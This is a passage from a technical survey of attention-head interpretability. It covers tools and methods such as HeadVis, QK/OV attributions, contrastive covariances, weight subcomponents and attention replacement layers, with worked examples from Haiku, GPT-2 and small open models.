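HeadVis, the tool that Luger and colleagues presented in May 2026, is meant to make this kind of check routine. It displays a head's attention patterns on many texts from a dataset, grouped by how strongly the head attends, so that a user can see weak cases as well as the strongest ones. It also offers:

- metrics for each head, such as the induction score, which is the average weight a head gives to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token;
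- projections, which plot the head's queries, keys and outputs for many token pairs in the few dimensions where they vary most;
- QK attributions for any pair of tokens, along with OV attributions, which pair features at the attended token with the output features they contribute to.

Luger and colleagues have released the interface as open source, with outlines of the code that prepares the data. Users have to complete that code for their own model, and they need a trained feature dictionary to get attributions. The release lacks the function for ranking all heads on a chosen pair of tokens, and Anthropic does not maintain it.

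Neuronpedia added a hosted version of HeadVis in June 2026. According to Lin and Chanin (2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*), it covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models and lets users search for the heads with the highest value of a metric. Their example is an induction head in a small Qwen model, which they found among 192 heads by its induction score. The head attends back to earlier copies of a beetle's Latin name.

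The induction score wouldn't find every such head, because it counts only exact repetitions. Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in Haiku's early layers commonly copy literally, while those in the middle layers often match more loosely. The rhyming head from the previous section is one of these looser heads. Its top OV attribution pairs a feature for "the current token is a newline" with one for "say newline", as in a head that copies literally. The usual description of an induction head therefore still fits it if we allow matches between sounds.

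### A head that counts characters, among other things

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, gives a good example of a head whose QK attribution led to a general rule. To break lines, the model has to count the characters in the current line and compare the count with the length of earlier lines. On one prompt, the head's top key feature was for a previous line of 40–60 characters, and its top query feature was for a current line of 35–50 characters so far.

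This suggested that the head compares the two lengths, so the researchers trained linear probes for every character count and line width up to 150 and passed them through the head's query and key matrices. The probe for each count then had a cosine similarity of about 1 with the probe for a slightly larger width, compared with at most 0.25 in the residual stream. The head therefore attends to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

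Other heads in the same circuit do the counting. On a wider range of text, some of these heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, attended instead to "@@", which marks the start of a section in a record of code changes. This let the researchers predict a failure on the original task. When they inserted "@@" into their original prose prompt without changing the line length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect, and many of the disruptive ones also came from code and drew the same heads' attention away from the previous newline.

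Luger and colleagues looked at an early-layer head from this study that helps to compute line width, and found that it does three unrelated things:

- It attends from a newline to an earlier newline, as the study had described.
- It attends between the parts of a long word, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- It attends between the parts of a year. Haiku's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first.

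In the projections, the queries, keys and outputs for these cases formed separate clusters. This is only a rough check, since the dimensions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention. But the three behaviours also accounted for most of the texts the researchers read, so it's reasonable to conclude that the head does several different things.

In prompts containing a year, the QK attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the particular three digits that followed. The head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although this pairing seems to imply a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. No attribution had revealed the limit. The researchers found it by trying different years in a fixed sentence, which is a simple test, but one that someone has to think of running. An attribution for 1776 is about the digits 776 and gives no information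 about 990, which may have a different feature with a different coefficient.

### Selecting answers, or selecting anything relevant

In the multiple-choice circuit, heads attend to the option that carries a "correct answer" feature and copy its letter. Luger and colleagues looked at the texts on which one of these heads was most active and found that none was a multiple-choice question.

The projections didn't help this time, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. The attributions were more useful. In every example, the OV circuit copied content from the attended token, and the QK circuit paired a key feature marking some content as relevant with a query feature that is active when the model is about to produce such content. This held for a multiple-choice question, a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, but the features were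 different in each. For instance, the multiple-choice query feature is never active together with the sentiment key feature.

To test whether the head does many jobs or one job that uses many features, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to a similar direction. The closest ones also mark relevant content, often in texts with no multiple-choice question. These features are nearly perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream, before the key matrix is applied. The researchers found the same result on the query side.

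If two key features become nearly the same vector after multiplication by the key matrix, they affect attention scores in nearly the same way for every query. The head's attention scores hardly differ between a correct option and other relevant content. In the same analysis of the line-width head, by contrast, the features most strongly linked to a year feature were all about years.

The researchers' best guess is that answer selection is one case of a single broader job, which helps the model repeat something from the text by identifying what it is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and "relevant content" is so vague that it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

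### The city that does not belong

The fourth head is the Haiku head that attends from a country to a foreign city. Its most attended tokens are mainly places, with some people and teams, but the relation was unclear from the texts in the dataset. In one text, the head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is better known as a Net. Luger and colleagues therefore wrote their own sentences. In these, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi but not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

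The pattern was then confirmed on the 185 sentences described earlier, each with four cities from the named country and one foreign city. The head favoured the foreign city in 98% of them, whereas a head that ignored nationality would do so in about 20%.

The head's geometry explains this result. As described earlier, its matrices make a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47. With the keys of cities elsewhere, the average is +0.01. (Both figures are measured after subtracting the average query and the average key.)

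These figures show that the head lowers the scores of cities in the named country and leaves the scores of other cities roughly unchanged. The softmax can turn this into a preference for the odd one out, without a feature for "the city that does not belong". Suppose five cities each get a score of 2 for being a place, and the four in the named country each lose 1.5. The foreign city then gets 53% of the attention among the five, and each of the others gets 12%.

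The same arithmetic could explain some of the confusing texts in the dataset. If all five cities were in the country, their scores would be equal and each would get a fifth of this attention, unless something else in the text had a higher score. Luger and colleagues found texts where the head attends between places in the same region with no odd one out, but they also found texts that have nothing to do with places. They think they have isolated part of what the head does with places, and they don't claim to explain even that part fully.

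The text about a trip to Zambia mentioned earlier, which also refers to Ivory Coast, shows why the examples are so hard to read. The head attends from "Ivory" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The top QK attribution pairs an Ivory Coast feature at the query with a Zambian feature at "a", which an earlier head wrote there after attending to the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The word "a" itself has no connection with Zambia, so nobody could have worked this out from the later head's attention patterns alone.

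The researchers then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the attention to "a":

| Name in place of "Ivory Coast" | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Original text | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the Zambian capital | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The low values for Zambia and Lusaka fit the idea that the head suppresses attention between things that belong together. But the median for the other countries is much closer to Zambia's 0.08 than to the original 0.87. Being a different country therefore seems to explain only part of the attention from "Ivory", and the rest must depend on something more specific to Ivory Coast. The direction also differs, since here the head attends from the country that doesn't fit, whereas in the test sentences it attends to the city that doesn't fit. Luger and colleagues plausibly regard both as cases of a broader behaviour,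 but that behaviour is not yet well defined.

Luger and colleagues' analyses also consider one pair of tokens at a time, so they could miss rules about which token a head prefers when several are present. Suppose a head gives A a score of 6, B a score of 3 and ten other tokens a score of 0. When A is present, it gets 93% of the attention and B gets 5%. Without A, B gets 67%. An explanation of a text with A would show the head attending to A, but would reveal little about what it does in the many texts without A. Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads work this way.

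### Several jobs in one head

The line-width head is probably not unusual. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that promotes the next item in a sequence and also completes acronyms, such as "AP" after "access points (". It called this the cleanest example then known of a language-model component with two distinct behaviours. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) searched the weights of models with up to 70 billion parameters for 20 relations, including translations and factual associations. It found that heads often implement several of these relations, sometimes from different categories.

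Kissane and colleagues tried to estimate how many heads have more than one job. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they looked at the ten features most closely tied to it by their SAEs' weights. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two jobs. They confirmed one case without using features. Head 2 in layer 10 copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps to predict the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. Removing it hurt performance on both tasks more than removing any other head in that layer.

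The true share of heads with several jobs could be lower than 90%, because Kissane and colleagues may have missed patterns at some levels of abstraction, as they acknowledge. For example, someone who read a list of the answer-selection head's features might find one for multiple choice and one for sentiment, and count two jobs. Only the comparison through the key matrix suggested that the two features belong together.

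When an MLP neuron responds to unrelated things, superposition is the usual explanation. A head can have several jobs without it, as Luger and colleagues point out, because of a difference in what the two can write. A neuron adds

$$a\,w$$

to the residual stream, where $a$ is its activation and $w$ is a fixed vector. If it is equally active on years and on long words, it adds the same vector in both cases. Later layers can tell the cases apart only by using other neurons as well, which is superposition.

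A head that attends almost entirely to position $k$ adds

$$W_{OV}\,x_k$$

This vector changes with the content at $k$. The line-width head can write in one direction when it attends to "1" and in a perpendicular one when it attends to "interpret". A later feature that reads only the first direction will respond to years but not to words, even if no other head contributes. A head with 64 dimensions can write in up to 64 mutually perpendicular directions.

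The QK circuit can keep jobs apart in a similar way by adding separate matches:

$$s_{qk} = (x_q \cdot a_1)(b_1 \cdot x_k) + (x_q \cdot a_2)(b_2 \cdot x_k)$$

Here $a_1$ and $b_1$ could be the directions for the two parts of a year, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ the directions for the two parts of a word. On a year, the second term is near zero, so an attribution would show only the first match.

Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head shares its three jobs with other heads. They propose trying to split it into three smaller heads, each with one job, and checking that together these reproduce its output. (Evidence that attention behaviours are spread over heads includes the weight components in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which typically span several heads, and about a quarter of the learned units in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank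 Sparse Decomposition* (2025), but Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in a real language model.)

### One job that needs many dimensions

Even if a head were split into separate jobs, some of those jobs could still be hard to describe. The Aunt Mary example needed two independent matches, so its table of feature pairs had a rank of at least two. A larger table could have a row for each of 50 countries and a column for each country's cities. If each country suppresses only its own cities, all the off-diagonal entries are zero and the table has rank 50. This rule can be stated in one sentence, but representing it exactly takes 50 matches, and a QK attribution for a text about France would show only one of them.

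Copying is another example. A head that copies whatever the model has marked as relevant needs an OV circuit that can carry many kinds of content without mixing them up. This is one reason the answer-selection head might be hard to describe in a few dimensions even if it has a single job. Luger and colleagues hope that most attention behaviours need only about two to six dimensions, since researchers have interpreted behaviours of that size. Some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions, and researchers have little experience interpreting those.

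Narrow data can make a behaviour look simpler than it is. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions were enough for Chinchilla's answer-letter heads, and that the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron. But they had subtracted the average first, and four points measured from their average cannot span more than three dimensions. The result may therefore reflect the number of options as much as how the heads work. The same heads might have needed more dimensions with ten options.

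### Testing a description on new text

Luger and colleagues say that if they had a precise description of the answer-selection head, they could check it against every text in the dataset. McDougall and colleagues did something close to this for a copy-suppression head. They deleted everything the head does except attending to earlier words that the model currently predicts as most likely to come next, and lowering the logits of those words. On web text, the remaining behaviour preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Theirs is still one of the better general accounts of a head's behaviour, although it doesn't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

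Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, automate the idea. They show a language model examples of a head's attention patterns and ask it to write a Python program that predicts the patterns from the text alone. They then score the program on text it was not written for:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum \min(A, \hat{A})}{\sum \max(A, \hat{A})}$$

where $A$ is the head's real attention weight for a pair of tokens, $\hat{A}$ is the program's prediction, and the sums run over all pairs. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%.

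Programs written for a particular head had an average overlap with it of only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in the larger TinyLlama. For over 95% of the heads in both models, a program written for some other head fitted better. Choosing the best program from the whole collection raised the averages to 61% and 67% (the paper also gives higher figures of 69% and 74%). These results show that a description based on a few examples can carry over poorly, even to more text of the same type. All the texts came from one collection of simple stories, so overlap on varied text could be lower still.

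Hayes and colleagues also substituted the programs for the models' real attention patterns. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with those the programs fit best, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by as little as 16% on average. In TinyLlama, however, deleting those heads did no more harm than replacing them, probably because many attend mainly to the first token and contribute little. A high overlap is also easier to achieve for such heads.

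A substantial share of heads stayed below 60%, and heads like the one in the Zambia text would be especially hard for a program to capture. To predict that head's attention from "Ivory" to "a", the program would have to identify the nonprofit as Zambian and infer that an earlier head had already passed this information to "a".

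## Explaining attention scores with subspaces and weight components

A QK attribution can only be as good as the SAE that supplies its features. If the SAE reconstructs the residual stream badly, much of the score ends up in error terms. If it splits one concept into ten similar features, one match turns into a hundred small terms. An SAE also spends features on whatever varies in the residual stream, whether or not any head responds to it. Wynroe and Sharkey ran into this in GPT-2. Dictionaries that they trained to minimise ordinary reconstruction error needed about 16,000 features to reproduce attention patterns as well as their 2,400-feature dictionaries, which they had trained on the patterns themselves. (They hadn't put much effort into tuning the larger ones.)

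Two approaches from 2026 split the attention score without a feature dictionary. One looks for the directions in a head's queries and keys that carry a property the researcher has chosen. The other splits the weight matrices that produce the queries and keys.

### Contrastive covariances

Lee and colleagues, who presented their method at the machine learning conference ICML, start from a simple idea. If a head matches tokens on some property, its queries and keys should be related differently when the property matches than when it doesn't. Write $\mathbf{q} = W_Q x_q$ and $\mathbf{k} = W_K x_k$ for a query vector and a key vector. The method then works as follows:

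1. For each query, take one key that matches it on the chosen property and one that doesn't, keeping everything else the same as far as possible.
2. Multiply every coordinate of the query by every coordinate of the matching key, which gives a matrix, and average this matrix over many examples: $C^+ = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^T \mid \text{match}]$.
3. Do the same for the keys that don't match: $C^- = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^T \mid \text{no match}]$.
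4. Subtract: $\Delta C = C^+ - C^-$.
5. Apply the singular value decomposition, $\Delta C = U \Sigma V^T$, and keep the fewest leading directions that account for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values.

The directions kept from $U$ span the property's subspace for queries, and those kept from $V$ span its subspace for keys. Their number is the property's rank. (The matrices are covariances only in a loose sense, because the researchers don't subtract the means.)

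For example, take an invented head with two-dimensional queries and keys. The first coordinate is +1 for animals and −1 for plants, and the second is +1 for plurals and −1 for singulars. The property of interest is animal or plant. Matching keys agree with the query in the first coordinate, so the average product there is 1, and for the other keys it is −1. Suppose that the second coordinates agree slightly more often than not, with an average product of 0.3, and that the two coordinates are unrelated. Then

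$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.3 cancels because number has the same distribution in both sets of keys. Only the first coordinate remains, so the property has rank one.

The singular directions in attention-causal communication come from the head's weights alone, and researchers have to interpret them afterwards, whereas here the choice of examples determines the meaning in advance.

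### A task with a known answer

To check the method, Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads on a task whose hidden variables they had chosen. Each head receives 16 items, each combining a label, noise, and two hidden variables. A separate selector vector contains the same two variables as one of the items, encoded differently. The head has to attend to that item and output its label.

When the head had enough dimensions to hold both variables, the method recovered the rank of each. In one case, the first variable consisted of three values, each plus or minus one. When the queries and keys were projected onto its subspace, they fell on the eight corners of a cube, as expected.

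The researchers then tested whether these subspaces control attention. They took the keys of two items and swapped only the parts that lie in a subspace:

$$\mathbf{k}_1' = \mathbf{k}_1 + V_r V_r^T(\mathbf{k}_2 - \mathbf{k}_1)$$

and the reverse for $\mathbf{k}_2$, where $V_r$ holds the $r$ directions kept for keys. Swapping the parts for both variables moved all the attention from the right item to the other one. Swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less, although this comparison loses its force when the two variables nearly fill the head, since any subspace that large contains most of the key.

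The task also showed two weaknesses in the method. When the head had too few dimensions, it represented both variables in shared directions, and the method recovered the wrong ranks. Even with enough dimensions, the head sometimes split a variable into independent parts, which a contrast built for the whole variable can't reveal. The method finds the property that the researcher chose to test, which may not be the unit the head uses.

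### Categories and bindings in language models

Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They first studied filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a given category. For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), they contrasted the keys of items in the category with those of items outside it. Each category had rank one, so all five fit in a five-dimensional subspace.

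A rank of one is expected if the queries within a category, which are all used to find the same thing, are nearly identical. $\Delta C$ is then roughly the average query multiplied by the difference between two average keys, and any such product has rank one. The swaps on 1,000 new lists are better evidence. Swapping the parts of two keys that lie in the five-dimensional subspace moved attention (for example, from a fruit to an animal) far more than swapping their parts in a random subspace did. It didn't move all the attention, so the heads must also respond to something outside the subspace.

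The second study concerned binding, which is how a model keeps track of what belongs with what. Suppose that a text puts a hat in box O and jam in box Z, then asks where the jam is. A head can find the right box by order (the jam came second, so look for the second box) or by identity (look for the box that came with jam). With nine objects and nine boxes per prompt, Lee and colleagues built a separate contrast for each:

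- For order, they asked about the same object every time while shuffling its place in the list. They contrasted the box in the matching place with the other boxes.
- For identity, they made a copy of each prompt with the object replaced, such as jam by a pen. The place stayed the same, so only the object differed between the box in the original and the box in the copy.

The order subspace usually had rank two or three, and the identity subspace had rank nine or ten. Neither rank seemed to depend on the number of objects in the prompts, once there were enough of them. Swapping either part alone moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. The researchers tested the order subspace on objects that hadn't appeared in the question when they built the contrast, so the subspace isn't tied to one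 object.

### How much of the score remains unexplained

To split a score, Lee and colleagues split the query. They first take out the part in the order subspace, then the part of what is left that lies in the identity subspace, and keep the rest as a remainder:

$$\mathbf{q} = \mathbf{q}_{\text{order}} + \mathbf{q}_{\text{identity}} + \mathbf{q}_{\perp}$$

Multiplying each part by the key gives three terms that add up to the score:

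$$s_{qk} = \mathbf{q}_{\text{order}}^T\mathbf{k} + \mathbf{q}_{\text{identity}}^T\mathbf{k} + \mathbf{q}_{\perp}^T\mathbf{k}$$

If the two subspaces overlap, the shared part is attributed to order, because the order component is removed first. The key is not decomposed, so each term is more like the marginal of a query feature than the contribution of a query-key feature pair. The order term measures what the order part of the query contributed, but some of that contribution could come from something in the key other than order.

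Lee and colleagues show the result for one head and one text. Identity contributed more than order there, perhaps only because its subspace is larger. The split also revealed errors that the attention pattern might hide. The order part raised the score of one wrong box, and the identity part raised the score of another. Some of the score remained unexplained at each token, and they give no average over heads or texts, so the typical size of this remainder is unknown. The total remainder would also be a poor guide to what the chosen properties leave out, since only differences between the boxes affect attention. The incomplete swaps are probably the more useful sign that something is missing.

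### Splitting the weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, researchers from Goodfire and the training programme MATS, with an independent colleague, look for parts in the model's weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction of its input, $v_c$, and writes one direction of its output, $u_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the matrix can be split in many ways, and training determines which split is used.

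To do this, the researchers train a second network to predict how necessary each subcomponent is at every token, on a scale from zero to one. They call this value the subcomponent's causal importance. Training favours decompositions in which few subcomponents are important at any token. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant ones are switched off, wholly or partly, in any combination. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers use random ones and ones chosen adversarially to disrupt the output as much as possible.

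*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) used an earlier version of the method, which had no adversary, to recover the expected two-step circuit in a toy induction model.

The new study decomposed a whole small language model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were ever in use, and about 205 were in use at a typical token.

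Putting the subcomponents of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ into the formula for the attention score of head $h$ gives

$$s^h_{qk} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_q)\;\big(u_c^h\big)^T R_{k-q}\, u_{c'}^h\;(v_{c'} \cdot x_k)$$

Here $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents, and $R_{k-q}$ is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. The formula leaves out the remainder terms, which would make the sum exact. The first and last factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the subcomponents. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance.

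As with feature pairs, the same two readings can raise the score at one distance and lower it at another. Plotting the middle factor against distance shows how a pair of readings affects the score at every distance, without requiring a prompt.

All the heads in a layer share the same reading directions and differ only in their writing directions. Each pair of query and key subcomponents therefore has a term in every head, so one pair can describe a behaviour that several heads share. There are also relatively few pairs. The model's second layer used 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs, whereas a single score in the later layers of GPT-2 had about 10,000 feature pairs.

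### Three behaviours in one layer

In the second layer, the most typical previous-token head gives about 60% of its attention to the preceding token, but other heads attend there too. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each important at over 96% of tokens, account for most of this attention. In most of the heads, their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative further back. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect on this attention. This is convincing evidence that the model has one previous-token mechanism spread over several heads.

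The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common function words. This pair is strongest at longer distances, and different heads use it at different ranges. The pair apparently lets the model attend back to the last boundary in the text, which would help it close brackets or continue a list.

The third behaviour depends more on content. A query subcomponent responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only if "it", "there" or "here" came before. This is because its response is multiplied by those of two key-side subcomponents, so it contributes little without a suitable key. One of these responds to "it", and the other mainly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". The mechanism is crude, since a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

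### Joining the QK and OV parts

A pair of query and key subcomponents shows why a head attended to a token but not what it copied. To connect the two, the researchers first checked which value subcomponents tend to be important at the same tokens as a given key subcomponent. The key subcomponents for "it" and "there" had the same four most likely value subcomponents, so the two matches seem to move similar information. One other value subcomponent was paired only with the key subcomponent for "there". These statistics show which subcomponents tend to occur together, but not what a head copied on a particular prompt.

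For single prompts, the researchers built attribution graphs in which query, key, value and output subcomponents are all nodes. An edge from source $c'$ to target $c$ is

$$E_{c' \to c} = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'}$$

where $a$ is how strongly a subcomponent reads its input and $g$ is its causal importance. The asterisk means that stop-gradients block any influence that passes through other subcomponents. The attention patterns are not frozen, so queries and keys have edges of their own. The price is that these edges are less reliable when a head's softmax is saturated.

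Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. The largest edge into this output comes from an attention output subcomponent in the last layer, and removing that subcomponent changes the top prediction to "his". The subcomponent's largest inputs come from a key subcomponent and a value subcomponent at "princess". The key subcomponent is active on almost every token, so the model attended to "princess" simply because it was the previous token. The value subcomponent carries the information that the person is female.

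A second prompt, "< u , v", involves a more specific search. The model predicts ">" next with a probability of 0.547. Attention in the second layer first brings information about the open bracket to "v". This information helps activate the third layer's query subcomponents for opening delimiters, which match key subcomponents at "<". Removing the third layer's attention output at "v" lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket but could no longer match it to the opening one. A graph with frozen attention patterns could show the bracket information moving, but not how the second layer's attention affected where the third layer attended.

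These graphs are large, and the one for "her" has 150 subcomponents even after pruning. When the researchers pruned without the adversary, only six remained, and they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. But once an adversary could choose which of the other subcomponents to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A short, readable circuit can therefore produce an answer while leaving out most of what the model does to reach it. The researchers suspect that many published circuits have this problem.

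### Comparison with feature pairs

| | Feature pairs | Contrastive covariances | Weight subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | A trained SAE | A property and examples that isolate it | A decomposition of the model's weights |
| Do the parts sum to the score? | Yes, with bias and error terms | Yes, with a remainder for everything else | Yes, with the remainder matrices |
| Do they hold across prompts? | Coefficients do (at a fixed distance), but the active pairs change | Tested on new prompts of the same type | Trained to, on general text |
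| Link to graph edges | Head loadings | None so far | Queries and keys are nodes in the graph |

Contrastive covariances take the least compute of the three methods, since they need no training, but they only test for distinctions that a researcher has already thought of. A researcher could contrast aunts' names with other names in the Aunt Sally prompt, but would first have to suspect that the head distinguishes them. Kamath and colleagues instead found this distinction by reading a ranked list of feature pairs. Weight subcomponents don't require a guess either, but they need a great deal of training and have so far been applied only to a model far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

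All three sums are exact, so they should be judged by how much of the score they leave unlabeled. The weight decomposition leaves little. With all its subcomponents on and the remainders left out, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 originally, so the full list of pairs is accurate. A list short enough to read is considerably less accurate, because keeping only the subcomponents marked as important raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training.

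The weight decomposition also has the strongest case for holding across prompts. When the researchers allowed eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders given more features used nearly all of them. This suggests that the method avoids splitting one mechanism into many narrow ones. But its resistance to the adversary is limited. The output changed only moderately when the adversary spent 20 steps searching for a damaging combination, but was unrecognisable after 160. The researchers don't yet know how much resistance they need to combine explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model. In a LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of them said the method would also struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if they were all active on every token.

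Only feature pairs currently connect to the kind of attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. The weight decomposition has its own graphs, whose nodes are pieces of weight matrices and not concepts in the residual stream. Contrastive covariances have no graph, but adding them to one looks feasible. If $u$ is a direction in a property's query subspace, then

$$u^T\mathbf{q} = (W_Q^T u)\cdot x_q$$

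so $W_Q^T u$ is a direction in the residual stream. It could serve as the target of a backward pass, as the toxicity probe did for Palit and colleagues, and the resulting edges would show which earlier features put the property into the query. The same calculation with $W_K$ would do this for the key.

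## Learned replacements for attention layers

Transcoders replace MLP layers with more readable features. Several projects have tried to do the same for attention by training a substitute layer in which each part has a single recognisable function.

An attention layer is harder to replace than an MLP layer. An MLP layer's output at a token depends only on the input at that token, so a transcoder feature needs just one direction to read from and one to write to. A unit that replaces part of an attention layer also needs a rule for choosing which earlier tokens to read from. It can learn this rule or reuse the attention patterns of the heads it replaces. Reusing the patterns makes training easier, but the units then explain those patterns no better than a graph with frozen attention patterns does.

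Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a series of attempts at Anthropic to learn replacements for attention layers in *Progress on Attention*. They ask readers to treat the results like early findings shared at a lab meeting. OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University, developed another design, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*.

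| Design | What one unit does | Source of its attention patterns | Can it explain them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention replacement layer | Acts as a simple attention head | Learned | In principle |
| Multi-token transcoder | Moves one feature between tokens, using a mixture of heads | The model's own, frozen | No |
| Attention-output SAE | Describes part of what a layer wrote | The model's own | No |
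| QK diagonalisation | Matches one query feature with one key feature | Learned by imitating the model's | Yes, if the imitation is accurate |
| Lorsa | Reads one direction at earlier tokens and writes one direction | Learned, and shared by groups of units | It explains its own patterns |

### Many simple heads instead of a few complex ones

The attention replacement layer, the most ambitious of Anthropic's designs, has many more heads than the original layer. It is trained to produce the same output from the same input while keeping each head's QK and OV circuits simple. If this worked, each head would perform one function, and its own QK circuit would show why it attends where it does.

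The penalty for complexity has to separate jobs in the right places. A rule such as completing "keep … in" with "mind" needs only one direction for each of the query, the key, the content and the output. Several unrelated rules of this kind should go to separate heads. Copying should stay in one head, although it has to match and carry many different words. Jermyn and colleagues found a penalty with both properties:

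$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\;\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

The two matrices are the head's QK and OV circuits. The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so it grows with the number of independent directions the matrix uses.

For example, suppose β = 3/4 and every direction has a strength of 1. Three unrelated rules in a single head have a penalty of (3 × 3)^(3/4), or about 5.2, while three separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, or 3 in total. A copying head with four matches and four directions to copy has a penalty of (4 × 4)^(3/4) = 8. Splitting it into four heads, each with all four matches but only one direction to copy, raises the total to 4 × 4^(3/4), or about 11.3. The penalty is therefore lower when the rules are in separate heads and the copying is in one head.

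Some heads in the replacement layer implemented single rules or induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers mainly suspect that they had not optimised the training well. Running large numbers of heads efficiently was difficult, there were many settings to choose, and they had no clear measure of which version was better. They think the approach could probably work, though not easily. They moved on to simpler experiments that each addressed one part of the problem.

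### Borrowing the model's attention patterns

Multi-token transcoders leave the formation of attention patterns aside and concentrate on what moves between tokens. Each feature has three parts:

- an encoder, which reads the residual stream at the source token, much as an SAE does;
- a fixed weight for each head in the layer, which determines how the feature moves;
- a decoder, which writes at the destination token.

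If feature $i$ has activation $z_i(k)$ at position $k$ and weight $\lambda_{ih}$ for head $h$, the amount that arrives at position $q$ is

$$m_i(q) = \sum_k \Big(\sum_h \lambda_{ih}\, A^h_{qk}\Big)\, z_i(k)$$

Suppose a feature has weights of 0.7 and 0.5 for two heads, which attend to a token with weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The feature's own attention weight for that token is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.76. If its activation there is 2, then 1.52 arrives. (Jermyn and colleagues call the fixed weights a head loading vector. Unlike the loadings on a graph edge, they do not change with the prompt.)

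The researchers trained these 100,000-feature transcoders on single layers of an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be reversed, writing a positive value before the reversal and a negative value after it.

The weights for heads can also be negative. A common type of feature attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, so it cancelled out when both tokens had the same content and responded when the content changed. Jermyn and colleagues aren't sure what this is for, but suggest a comparison with edge detectors in image processing.

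They also tested whether it helps to learn the features and how they move at the same time. In one comparison, they first trained an encoder as an SAE, then learned one attention head per feature to move it. These features were much harder to interpret than those from transcoders trained as a whole. They also reconstructed the layer about as well or worse, except when very few features were active. The researchers conclude that where a model attends and what it copies are probably linked, so it makes sense to study them together.

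A multi-token transcoder can't explain why the model attended to a token. Its features inherit the heads' attention patterns, so it can show at most that certain heads attended there.

Attention-output SAEs have the same limitation. They decompose a layer's output after its heads have attended. They are easier to train because they need only one token's activations at a time, while a multi-token transcoder needs the whole text. However, an SAE feature has no fixed set of heads. Its activations also show only where information arrives, while a multi-token transcoder's features are active at the source as well.

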